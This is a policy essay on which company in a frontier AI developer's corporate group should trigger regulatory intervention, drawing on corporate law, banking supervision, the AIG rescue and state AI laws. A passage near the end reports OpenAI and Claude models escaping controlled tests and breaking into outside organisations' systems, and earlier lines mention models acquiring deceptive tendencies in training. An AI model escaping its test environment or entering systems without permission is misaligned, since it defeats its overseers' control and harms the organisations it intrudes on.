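# Which company in a corporate group should trigger regulatory intervention in frontier AI

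## Companies, groups and early intervention

A small number of developers train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Each developer has one public name, but most are corporate groups made up of a parent company and the companies it controls, each a separate legal person. One company in a group may train a model, another may own the data centres, another may sell access to customers in Europe, and the parent may decide what all of them do.

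Some governments want the power to intervene before a frontier AI developer fails or causes serious harm, with measures that could range from an order to fix a security weakness to a public takeover. A law granting this power must specify whose condition justifies using it. If it covers only the company that trains the model, a regulator may miss trouble at the parent that pays for the training. Serious trouble at a subsidiary may also go unnoticed if the regulator assesses only the group as a whole and the parent is strong. Few writers on AI governance have addressed this choice directly. Most positions on it are inferred from statutes, from bills and from banking law, where regulators have faced a similar choice for decades.

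### Separate persons under common control

A company is a legal person. It can own property, borrow, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it remains the same person when its shareholders change. The House of Lords established this for English law in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co* (1897), which concerned a failed company whose shares were almost all owned by one bootmaker. It held that the debts belonged to the company, so creditors could not collect them from the bootmaker. Courts in the United States and most other countries start from the same rule.

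Separate legal personality comes with limited liability, which means that shareholders, including parent companies, can ordinarily lose only what they paid for their shares. A parent can therefore place a risky business in a subsidiary and, if the business collapses, keep its other assets out of the creditors' reach. Courts sometimes set the separation aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they do so rarely and mostly where an owner has used the company for fraud or has ignored its separateness altogether. Legislatures have more freedom to change this default. They can impose duties on a parent directly, provided the statute does so clearly.

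A Dutch dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI business, illustrates the default in practice. Offlimits (2026), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, summoned X Corp. and X Internet Unlimited Company as separate defendants, which run the social network X from Texas and Ireland respectively. The bailiff had to send papers to Texas under a 1965 convention on serving documents abroad. A regulator's order faces the same obstacle because it binds the companies it names, and a sister company can reply that the order was not addressed to it.

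Companies in a group are linked by control, which is the power to decide what a company does, usually by choosing its board of directors. An affiliate of a company is one that controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, though statutes word this differently. The differences matter because the size of a shareholding is a poor guide to who controls an AI developer.

### How five developers arrange their companies

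OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning that its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares when the restructuring closed, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. But the Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace directors at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across both organisations. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan, says the Foundation also has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model.

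It is formally clear who controls OpenAI, but OpenAI's account of its structure does not identify which company within the Group trains the models or holds the model weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A chart on KidzSearch, a wiki mirror that is a weak source, lists further companies, including OpenAI OpCo, LLC, but does not establish which company trains the models or holds the weights. Since 2024, European users have contracted with an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited.

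Formal control may also be less effective in a crisis. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary, and Altman was back within five days (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. OpenAI has since changed its structure, and the Foundation's rights are now more explicit. Still, a regulator that addressed an order only to the controlling board would depend on staff whom the board might not be able to keep.

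Anthropic has a simpler group but a more complicated controller. The parent, Anthropic, PBC, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most customers deal with Anthropic, PBC, but under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited. Anthropic, PBC probably trains the models and holds the weights, but the commercial terms specify only which company signs the contract, not whether the Irish company has a copy of the weights or merely resells access.

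Two bodies share control of Anthropic, PBC. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust's share of the board is four of seven seats. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that the founders will still largely run the company, reading the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Founder control can also lapse. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins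 if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days in a row. When the transition ends, Anthropic redeems the founders' special share for nothing.

A statute would treat the founders' company as the controlling body if it defined control as holding more than half of the votes, but the Trust if it defined control as the power to appoint most of the board. Neither body trains a model or has customers, and neither is a parent company in the usual sense.

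The group of companies behind Grok shows how quickly corporate boundaries can change. In January 2025 xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) described xAI as a separate company from X Corp. That March xAI's parent bought X's parent, and in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI's parent. Musk announced in May that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company", as China Daily (2026) reported. The legal entities remained, though. That month business customers were still signing with X.AI LLC under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026). A few weeks later SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defined xAI as X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries. In August *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) still referred to an xAI subsidiary. Musk then rebranded SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence",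 as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

Consumers who use Grok now contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company, under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). This may well be X.AI LLC renamed, although the terms do not confirm it. The company describes itself in the terms as the developer of Grok, which is the closest the public record comes to identifying who trains the model. The terms also state that "we and our affiliates" own all rights in the service, a phrase that would fit almost any ownership arrangement for the weights. People who use Grok inside the social network X accept X's terms instead. X's terms for software developers define X as X Corp. for most of the world and X Internet Unlimited Company for most of Europe.

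Ownership of the data centres is no easier to trace. SpaceX calls the Colossus site in Memphis "our flagship data center", but "our" in the prospectus covers SpaceX and all its consolidated subsidiaries, so it does not show which company owns the site. Anthropic also has a contract for computing from SpaceX worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and the May announcement gave it access to Colossus 1. Anthropic therefore depends partly on a company in a rival's group to run its models. Product development has also extended beyond the group at times. Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, describes Grok 4.5 as a joint launch with the coding company Cursor, which was not yet a SpaceX subsidiary. There is little doubt that Musk controls the group. Axios put his share of SpaceX's votes at 85.1% before the company's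 listing in June 2026, and a class of shares with ten votes each lets him choose most of the board.

Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to describe because their AI work sits inside much larger businesses. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, describes the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic at length, but lists Google DeepMind only as a for-profit company that is part of Google, and Meta only as a for-profit company. Google DeepMind is the name of a unit that Google formed in 2023 by merging the British company DeepMind with its own Brain research team, so its staff and assets may be spread across several legal entities below the parent, Alphabet. Customers contract with Google LLC or, in much of Europe, with an Irish company. Meta Platforms, Inc. also deals with European users through an Irish subsidiary, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds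 a majority of the votes. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so it matters little which company holds the weights of those models.

The finances of these units are as unclear as their legal boundaries. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation to a law conference in Hamburg, notes that the annual reports of the big listed companies give no revenue figures for Gemini, Meta AI or Llama, and that Meta's entire AI risk disclosure for 2025 was one sentence. A regulator could not use the published accounts to judge the condition of the AI business separately from that of Alphabet or Meta.

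| Developer | Trains the models | Holds the weights | Contracts with customers | Has control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A company in OpenAI Group; which one is not public | Not public | An Irish subsidiary in the European Economic Area, a US company elsewhere | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Probably Anthropic, PBC | Probably Anthropic, PBC | Anthropic, PBC, or its Irish subsidiary in most of Europe | The Trust for most board seats, the founders' company for most other votes |
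| xAI (now SpaceXSI) | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, by its own account | Not public | The same company, or the X companies for Grok on X | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | A unit of Google; the legal entity is not public | Not public | Google LLC or an Irish company | Alphabet |
| Meta | A unit of Meta; the legal entity is not public | Anyone who downloaded them, for Llama | Meta Platforms, Inc. or an Irish subsidiary | Mark Zuckerberg |

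Developers generally have to disclose who contracts with customers, since a contract needs a party, and securities law requires listed companies to disclose who controls them. No comparable rule has made developers publish which legal person trains a model or keeps the weights, which are the facts regulators would most need to apply an intervention law.

### Coverage, trigger and persons bound

An intervention law has to answer three separate questions about which company it applies to, and it can answer each differently. Discussions of AI regulation often treat them as one question.

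The coverage test decides which companies fall under the law. Several US laws and bills define a "frontier developer" as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than a set amount of computing, usually 10^26 operations. Under some of these, affiliates' revenue then helps determine whether the heavier duties apply. The trigger is the finding or event that allows or obliges a regulator to act, such as a serious security breach or a company's inability to pay its debts. It must concern a particular company or group. The persons bound are the companies and people who must obey the resulting order.

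Suppose a law covered any company that trains a frontier model and belongs to a group with annual revenue above $10 billion. SpaceX reported revenue of $18.67 billion for 2025, so the law would cover SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC whatever the LLC itself earned, assuming it does the training. Suppose also that the LLC could no longer pay the staff who watch for misuse of Grok, and that the law made this a trigger for intervention. If the regulator ordered only the LLC to suspend the service, Grok might keep running on X, where users contract with X Corp. or its Irish sister company. An effective order would have to bind those two companies as well, and possibly whichever company operates the data centre. The law would apply because of the parent's revenue, and the regulator would intervene because of the LLC's condition, but the order would also bind companies that had no such problem themselves.

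Confusion arises when a statute uses one defined term to measure a company's size, to determine whose trouble allows a regulator to act, and to determine who must obey. A definition of "developer" that includes affiliates' revenue measures size, but it does not by itself allow a regulator to act because an affiliate is in trouble, or require the affiliate to obey. Reading those powers into the definition would go against the default rule that each company is a separate legal person, and a court would probably want clearer wording.

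The choice of which company to monitor can also change what a regulator sees. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI's parent just after the takeover as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX's, much of it from Musk's other businesses. A financial trigger based on xAI alone might have been met in January. In March, a regulator applying the same trigger to the enlarged group would have assessed the accounts of one of the largest private companies in the United States, although the AI business inside it was the same. Whether the group's finances should reassure the regulator depends on whether SpaceX was bound to keep supporting its new subsidiary, and limited liability means that a parent ordinarily is not.

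### Early intervention and resolution

In early intervention, a regulator imposes corrective measures while a company can still recover. The company keeps its owners and usually its managers, but it must take specific steps, such as carrying out a recovery plan, raising money, dropping a line of business or replacing a director. Resolution comes later, when a public authority takes over, sells or winds down a failing company in an orderly way. The authority can override shareholders, and often creditors, to keep essential functions going.

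For a frontier developer, early intervention might mean an order to restore a depleted security team, postpone a release or admit outside evaluators. Resolution might mean that an authority takes custody of the weights, keeps hospitals and other dependent customers connected for a time, and sells or closes the rest. It is reasonable to let a regulator begin early intervention on weaker evidence than resolution, because a mistaken early order causes a company some expense and delay and the regulator can withdraw it, while a mistaken resolution destroys the owners' investment and may be impossible to undo. A law might also have the regulator assess different companies at the two stages, for example the training company for early correction and the whole group before a takeover.

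The vocabulary comes from banking, where the problem first arose. Ordinary insolvency law serves creditors and is too slow to protect a bank's depositors and payment systems. In 1991 the United States introduced "prompt corrective action", which requires supervisors to tighten restrictions as a bank's capital falls. The European Union's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 separates early intervention from resolution, which is available only once the authorities find a bank "failing or likely to fail". Banks also typically belong to groups, with deposits in one company, computer systems in another and funding at the parent. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, its companies went into separate proceedings under separate national laws, and lawmakers writing the later rules had to decide when trouble in one company should count against the others. The same question now arises in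 AI law, where there is little experience so far to help answer it.

The analogy with banks is weakest on what counts as failure. Supervisors judge banks largely by capital and liquidity, which banks report in a standard form, and a bank is dangerous to the public mainly because it may run out of money. An AI developer can be dangerous even when it has enough money. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal, against commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Those figures help show whether it can pay its suppliers, but they don't measure another risk in the same prospectus, reported by International Business Times, of an AI incident with damages too large for the company to insure against. A trigger copied from banking law would detect a shortage of cash but could miss such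 an incident at a developer with plenty of it.

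## The case for the corporate group

The argument for judging the whole group is that control over safety may be split among its companies. A developer's ability to build and run a frontier model safely depends on who can access the weights, how many people monitor for misuse, whether there is money to pay them, and who decides when to release the model. The parent may set the security budget and a service company may employ the security staff, while the training company has neither the money nor the authority to replace those staff.

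A group can also be in serious trouble without any single company looking alarming. Suppose a parent has borrowed heavily, its training company has lost a quarter of its security engineers, and its data-centre company is late in paying suppliers. A regulator that looked at each company separately might find three manageable problems. Together, they mean that the group cannot afford to replace its engineers and may soon lose the computers on which it monitors its models. If the regulator judged the group as a whole, it would also matter less where the parent chose to put its debts or staff.

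The case for a group-level trigger in AI law has to draw on a proposal to regulate AI developers as organisations, on banking supervision and on European competition law. These all serve somewhat different purposes.

### Regulating the developer and not the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers because of the kind of organisation they are, whatever models they are training. Most proposals at the time relied on a technical threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability by using more computing power after training, while answering a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but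 could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Training computation is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs, the computing used to generate synthetic training data and, for a model that keeps learning after release, the computing used to run it.

A law could instead refer to dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to measure these abilities, and that developers would have a reason not to look for them. They also object to laws aimed at particular uses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments wherever AI could materially affect someone's access to jobs, credit or similar services, which might have caught an employer just for advertising a job on social media. A model may also develop a tendency to deceive during training, which the people who later use it can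 neither see nor correct.

They think frontier AI resembles finance more than pharmaceuticals. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because its maker grows careless. Several of the risks they list do not come from any model's properties. For example, a developer may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet new staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety body. Weaknesses can also spread, for instance when a developer uses a misaligned model to train other models or to watch for intruders.

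Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A developer could try to escape it by dividing the spending among sister companies. If three companies spent $400 million each, all would fall below the threshold, although together they spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has four techniques for looking past such arrangements, and that there are so few frontier developers that attempts at evasion would be easy to spot.

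The four techniques differ in strength. Veil piercing is a poor fit because courts use it sparingly and usually after the harm has occurred. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), one of the cases cited, a New York taxi owner had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court still dismissed the claim against him personally, though it let the injured man amend his complaint. Substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of several companies, is also exceptional. The appeals court refused it in *Owens Corning* (2005), the case cited to support it.

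The integrated enterprise test and the common control tests suit the purpose better because regulators already use them to decide which companies a law covers. The integrated enterprise test in labour law treats several companies as one employer if they have common ownership and management, interrelated operations and central control of labour relations. In 1965 the Supreme Court applied it to a group of broadcasting companies whose combined receipts brought them within the federal labour board's jurisdiction. Common control tests in banking depend mainly on whether one company holds 25% of another's votes, can choose most of its board, or otherwise has a controlling influence.

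The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), would write a test of this kind into the law itself. It would cover developers that spend $1 billion over 36 months, counting spending by affiliates under common control, and its definition of control closely follows the banking criteria. The draft deals with the splitting objection more convincingly than the doctrines in the earlier argument do.

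### From coverage to intervention

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue only about which developers the law should cover. They use "trigger" to mean the test that brings a developer under the law, and they take no position on what the law should then require, though they mention possibilities from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants. Some of their reasoning does not also support a group-level trigger for intervention.

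They like spending as a test because it is fairly stable and easy to check. But a trigger for intervention has to respond when something goes wrong, and a developer's spending might not change in the week after thieves copy its weights. In a financial crisis its spending would probably fall, which could take the developer outside the law just as it became more dangerous. For example, a developer might spend $1.5 billion in 2026 and then, short of money, $300 million a year. The sample clause would stop covering it at the start of 2028. Ball's 36-month window would keep it covered until late 2029 if it spent evenly through each year. An intervention law would need a long window like this, or a rule that a developer stays covered until the regulator releases it.

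Their point about rewarding ignorance applies fully here. If finding dangerous behaviour allows a regulator to intervene, a developer has a reason to avoid finding it, whichever company in the group the law names. In a note, they accept that a law might reasonably impose requirements on any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, but they advise caution. This is the closest they come to a trigger for intervention, and it concerns the developer's model and does not mention the condition of its group.

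The organisational risks on their list, such as bad security, careless hiring and weak internal governance, also matter for intervention, and a regulator has to examine the organisation to find them. But that organisation may be a single company or a unit within one. Ball and Ramakrishnan usually write about an "entity", and allow that in some cases it may be a closely related group of entities. At Anthropic or OpenAI, where almost everything the group does is AI, it makes little practical difference whether the regulator examines the company or the group. At Alphabet, a regulator could investigate every risk on the list without assessing the health of the advertising business that earns most of the group's money.

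### How banking and competition law treat a group

Banking law gives more direct support for looking at the whole group. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, the Federal Reserve supervises companies that own American banks and assesses the parent and its subsidiaries together, an approach called consolidated supervision. It relies on accounts that treat the group as one business and cancel out dealings between its members. Suppose a parent borrows $1 billion and uses the money to buy new shares in its subsidiary. The subsidiary's own accounts show $1 billion of capital that it never has to repay, while the consolidated accounts show $1 billion of debt. An AI training company funded this way could look secure until its parent's lenders refused to renew their loans. A regulator would have to look at the group to see the danger in advance.

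Supervisors also expect the parent to support a subsidiary bank in trouble. The Federal Reserve's "source of strength" policy requires a bank holding company to stand ready to use its resources for this purpose. The policy's legal force was in doubt for years. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve could not make MCorp, a Texas holding company, put money into its failing banks. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 1991 without deciding whether the Federal Reserve had this power. Congress wrote the duty into statute in 2010. The 1991 law on prompt corrective action imposes a narrower duty. A bank that falls below its minimum capital must submit a plan to restore it, and the regulator may accept the plan only if the companies that control the bank guarantee it, up to 5% of the bank's assets.

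An AI law could similarly require a parent to keep paying for security and misuse monitoring at a subsidiary that could no longer afford them. SpaceX would then have had to keep supporting xAI after buying it, and a regulator could have taken some account of SpaceX's money when assessing xAI. Under both banking rules, though, a shortfall at the bank itself triggers the parent's duty, even though regulators watch the whole group and can call on the parent.

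Congress came closer to a group-level trigger once, in section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve to write rules for the "early remediation" of large bank holding companies. The requirements were to tighten as a company's financial condition worsened. The Federal Reserve proposed rules in 2011, based on measures such as consolidated capital, stress tests and failings in risk management, but left them out of the main package it completed in 2014. Supporters of a group-level trigger for AI therefore have a legislative precedent but very little practical experience to learn from.

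European competition law goes further in treating several companies as one. Its prohibitions apply to an "undertaking", meaning any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form. One undertaking may consist of several companies. If a parent exercises decisive influence over a subsidiary's conduct, the European Commission can fine the parent for the subsidiary's part in a cartel. Under the Court of Justice's judgment in *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Commission may presume that influence if the parent owns all the subsidiary's shares, unless the parent disproves it. The maximum fine is 10% of the whole undertaking's worldwide turnover.

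So a law can make a parent answerable for its subsidiary without proof of fraud and without piercing the corporate veil. But the concept of an undertaking determines who is responsible for a past infringement, and the Commission does not have to decide whether an undertaking is healthy or about to fail. An undertaking also does not always include the whole group. In *Sumal* (2021), a Spanish truck buyer sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary over a cartel that Daimler had joined. The Court of Justice held that the buyer had to show a specific link between the subsidiary's business and the infringement, because a parent with unrelated businesses may belong to several undertakings at once.

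### AIG and its group-level supervisor

The near-collapse of American International Group (AIG) in 2008 is probably the best-known case in which a small part of a group endangered all of it. AIG had a group-level supervisor at the time. It was the world's largest insurer, with more than $1 trillion in assets, and insurance brought in nearly 90% of its revenue. The trouble began mainly in a non-insurance subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance on bonds. Many of those bonds depended on risky American mortgages. Buyers of the swaps could demand cash as security if the bonds lost value or rating agencies downgraded AIG.

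According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *June Oversight Report* (2010), AIG's subsidiary Financial Products contributed about 7% of the group's income in 2006. In 2007 the subsidiary lost $11.5 billion, twice as much as it had earned since 1994. More than 90% of its losses in 2007 and 2008 came from a class of swaps that made up about 3% of its portfolio, and 125 of its roughly 44,000 contracts caused those losses. AIG had guaranteed everything the subsidiary owed, which let the subsidiary use AIG's excellent credit rating but also meant that AIG could not let it fail alone. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided an $85 billion loan facility. Authorised aid eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to *Financial Crisis* (2011) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The aid ended in 2013 with the Federal Reserve's loans repaid, according to the Congressional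 Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, supervised AIG at the group level because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. The bank's $1.1 billion in assets were about a thousandth of the group's. Finn (2010), testifying for the agency in *Statement of Michael E. Finn*, explained that Congress had designed the agency's powers over holding companies mainly to protect savings banks and their depositors, not to keep the holding companies themselves out of trouble.

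The agency did examine Financial Products. In March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses in the unit's stress testing and management of credit risk. In early 2007 it recommended that AIG reconsider the assumptions in its financial models, and in March 2008 it downgraded its rating of the group. In a letter that month, reported by Claims Journal (2008), it warned that AIG's oversight of the unit "lacks critical elements of independence, transparency, and granularity". But Finn describes no order to reduce the swaps. The binding measures he describes all concerned the savings bank: an agreement over its lending practices in June 2007 and restrictions on its dealings with the rest of AIG in September 2008.

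The agency's share of the blame is less clear. The Congressional Oversight Panel concluded that the agency had the power and the duty to make AIG reduce its risks. But the Panel also reported that the swaps themselves were outside the agency's authority, and it doubted that better regulation would have prevented the build-up. The agency's officials later admitted failures, according to *AIG Remains in TARP as TARP's Largest Investment* (2012), a report by SIGTARP, the inspector general for the bailout programme.

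AIG shows why someone needs to look at the whole group. The state regulators who supervised its insurance subsidiaries had no authority over Financial Products. Financial Products' swaps were only one of the two main sources of trouble that GAO identifies. The other was a programme in which the insurance subsidiaries lent securities in return for cash and put much of that cash into mortgage investments. Finn puts the programme at $90 billion at its peak. By the end of September 2008 it held roughly $40 billion of mortgage securities that had fallen in value to about $23.5 billion, and the borrowers wanted their cash back. Both businesses drained the group's cash at the same time, so a regulator responsible for only one of them would have badly underestimated how much AIG was about to need.

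The record gives much less reason to expect that a group-level supervisor will act on what it finds. The March 2008 downgrade came six months before the rescue, which might have been long enough to raise money or sell businesses in an orderly way, but it did not require AIG to do either. An AI regulator could fail in the same way if its statute let it examine the whole group but gave it a mandate to protect only, say, the customers of one subsidiary. A group-level trigger would need a duty to act and the power to give orders to the unit causing the trouble.

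### Conglomerates and the plans to break them up

Relying on the health of the group also has a serious weakness, as AIG's accounts show. AIG as a whole reported a profit of about $6.2 billion for 2007, when Financial Products lost $11.5 billion, and its equity before the bailout was $95.8 billion, according to SIGTARP. A trigger based on group profit or capital would probably not have been met. Advertising profits at Alphabet or Meta could similarly hide losses in an AI unit, perhaps for many years. Group-wide measures of security can mislead too, since a group may have thousands of capable security staff while the small team that guards the weights is overstretched.

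A trigger based on the group's finances could also prompt intervention for reasons unrelated to AI. If an accident grounded SpaceX's rockets for a year, the group's finances might deteriorate enough to meet the trigger even though Grok was no more dangerous than before. An order to sell assets or replace directors could then disrupt launch and satellite customers who have nothing to do with AI.

Supporters of the group approach can reply that a regulator can judge a group without averaging across its businesses. The Office of Thrift Supervision gave each holding company an overall rating, but its examiners were supposed to consider the risks of each line of business and the dealings between affiliates. An AI regulator could assess the AI business wherever in the group its staff and assets were, and consider the parent's condition only as far as the AI business depended on the parent. *Sumal*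 offers a legal model for drawing the boundary around an activity. The regulator would need separate accounts for the AI business, which the big listed groups do not publish, and rules for dividing the cost of data centres that serve both Gemini and Google's search engine.

This reply is good, but it concedes part of the original position. The regulator would judge an AI business that spans legal entities, and would look to the wider group mainly for information and money. The group's overall condition remains a sensible trigger for a developer such as Anthropic, which does little besides AI. For a conglomerate, it works better as an early warning that prompts closer inspection.

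Some American politicians would break up conglomerates. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill from the Office of Senator Sanders, would give a company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI 90 days to separate that business from all others. No company with a different kind of business could own the AI business or share directors with it. The group's health would then be a fair guide to the health of its AI business. The bill's definition of AI business includes data centres and computing hardware, so a separated group could keep its models and its computers together.

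Representative Pramila Jayapal would split those as well. Her proposed National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, partly modelled on national bank charters, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). A company that broke the terms or put the public in danger would have to shut down. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal adds that executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences.

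Under the proposal described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the rest. Federal safety inspectors could order an emergency shutdown directly. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and it could not take part in search or social media. When asked, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026).

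But the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures, according to Broadband Breakfast. It is an outline, not yet a bill, so a definition may follow. The definition matters because the law would cover the charter holder, a breach by that company would allow a shutdown, and that company would have to obey. For Grok, the charter holder could be the LLC that develops it, X Corp. or SpaceX. The $1 billion test has the same gap, since a subsidiary and its parent may have very different values. Banking law does not settle the question, because a bank's charter belongs to the bank alone and Congress needed a separate statute to regulate the companies that own banks.

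Breaking up groups would also mean that regulators miss some of what a developer depends on. A developer without data centres has to rent computing from another company, as Anthropic already does from SpaceX. If that supplier ran into trouble, the developer would suffer, but an assessment of the developer's own group would not cover the supplier.

### Investors with influence but without control

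Some of the companies with the most influence over AI developers are investors that do not control them. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 and no power to overrule it, yet its willingness to hire OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Such an investor could harm a developer more by withdrawing money or computing power than most subsidiaries could, but it falls outside a group defined by majority ownership.

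A broader definition of control would bring in some of these investors. Under Ball's draft, 25% of the votes is enough, so Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% would have made it an affiliate of OpenAI if the shares carried ordinary votes. The Sanders bill would leave Microsoft out because it borrows a tax rule for combining companies' receipts, which generally requires more than half the ownership. A fixed percentage is also unreliable, because a new issue of shares could lower an investor's stake from 27% to 24% without reducing its influence.

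Banking regulators address this by considering business ties as well as votes. Under rules adopted in 2020, the Federal Reserve presumes that an investor controls a company if the investor has at least 5% of the votes and its dealings with the company account for at least 10% of the company's revenue or expenses. For an investor with 15% of the votes, dealings worth 2% are enough. A similar rule would suit AI developers, since they may spend much of their budget with a cloud company that is also a shareholder. Investors could still avoid the rule by taking non-voting shares, unless the regulator could also find control based on the facts of a particular case.

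A wider group makes a group-level trigger less sensitive. If Microsoft counted as part of OpenAI's group, its profits would count too, so the combined group would look weak only once OpenAI was in desperate difficulty. The Sanders bill would give the US Treasury half the shares of every large AI company, which under a 25% test could make them all affiliates of one another. A statute could avoid both problems by using two definitions of the group. It could count only majority owners and those who appoint the board when assessing the group's condition, and use a lower threshold to decide which investors must give the regulator information, including notice before they withdraw funding or computing power.

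## The case for the company that trains the model

A frontier model acquires its most worrying abilities in training, and it can use them before any customer has access. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Neither case involved a customer, so a regulator would have needed to watch the companies that train the models, not just those that sell access.

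The company that trains a model is also likely to learn of problems with it first. It normally holds the weights, the logs of what the model did and the results of internal tests, and it employs the people who can interpret them. It can stop a training run or cut off staff access to the weights, which a sales subsidiary in Dublin probably cannot do. A regulator that assessed only this company would have one company to direct its orders to and could ignore Alphabet's advertising business or SpaceX's rocket business.

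Large training runs are also hard to hide. Caputo (2025) notes that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, has needed so much computing power and energy that regulators can track which companies are scaling it up. Regulators can also roughly predict what a run of a given size will produce. A regulator could therefore inspect a company's security while the model is still in training.

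This position is an inference from three state laws that define a developer by what it has trained, and from proposals to strengthen those laws. For example, OpenAI now wants California to require monitoring for serious incidents in models that are being trained or evaluated, according to Engadget.

### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used or intends to use that much computing. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or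 other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

The words "intends to use" in SB 53's definition of a frontier developer bring a company under the law on the first day of a training run, before a dangerous model exists. The words "has trained" keep the company covered after the run ends, even if it sells the model. But a buyer that acquires finished weights and trains nothing is not a frontier developer. If a bankrupt training company sold its weights, SB 53 would still cover the seller but might not cover the new owner.

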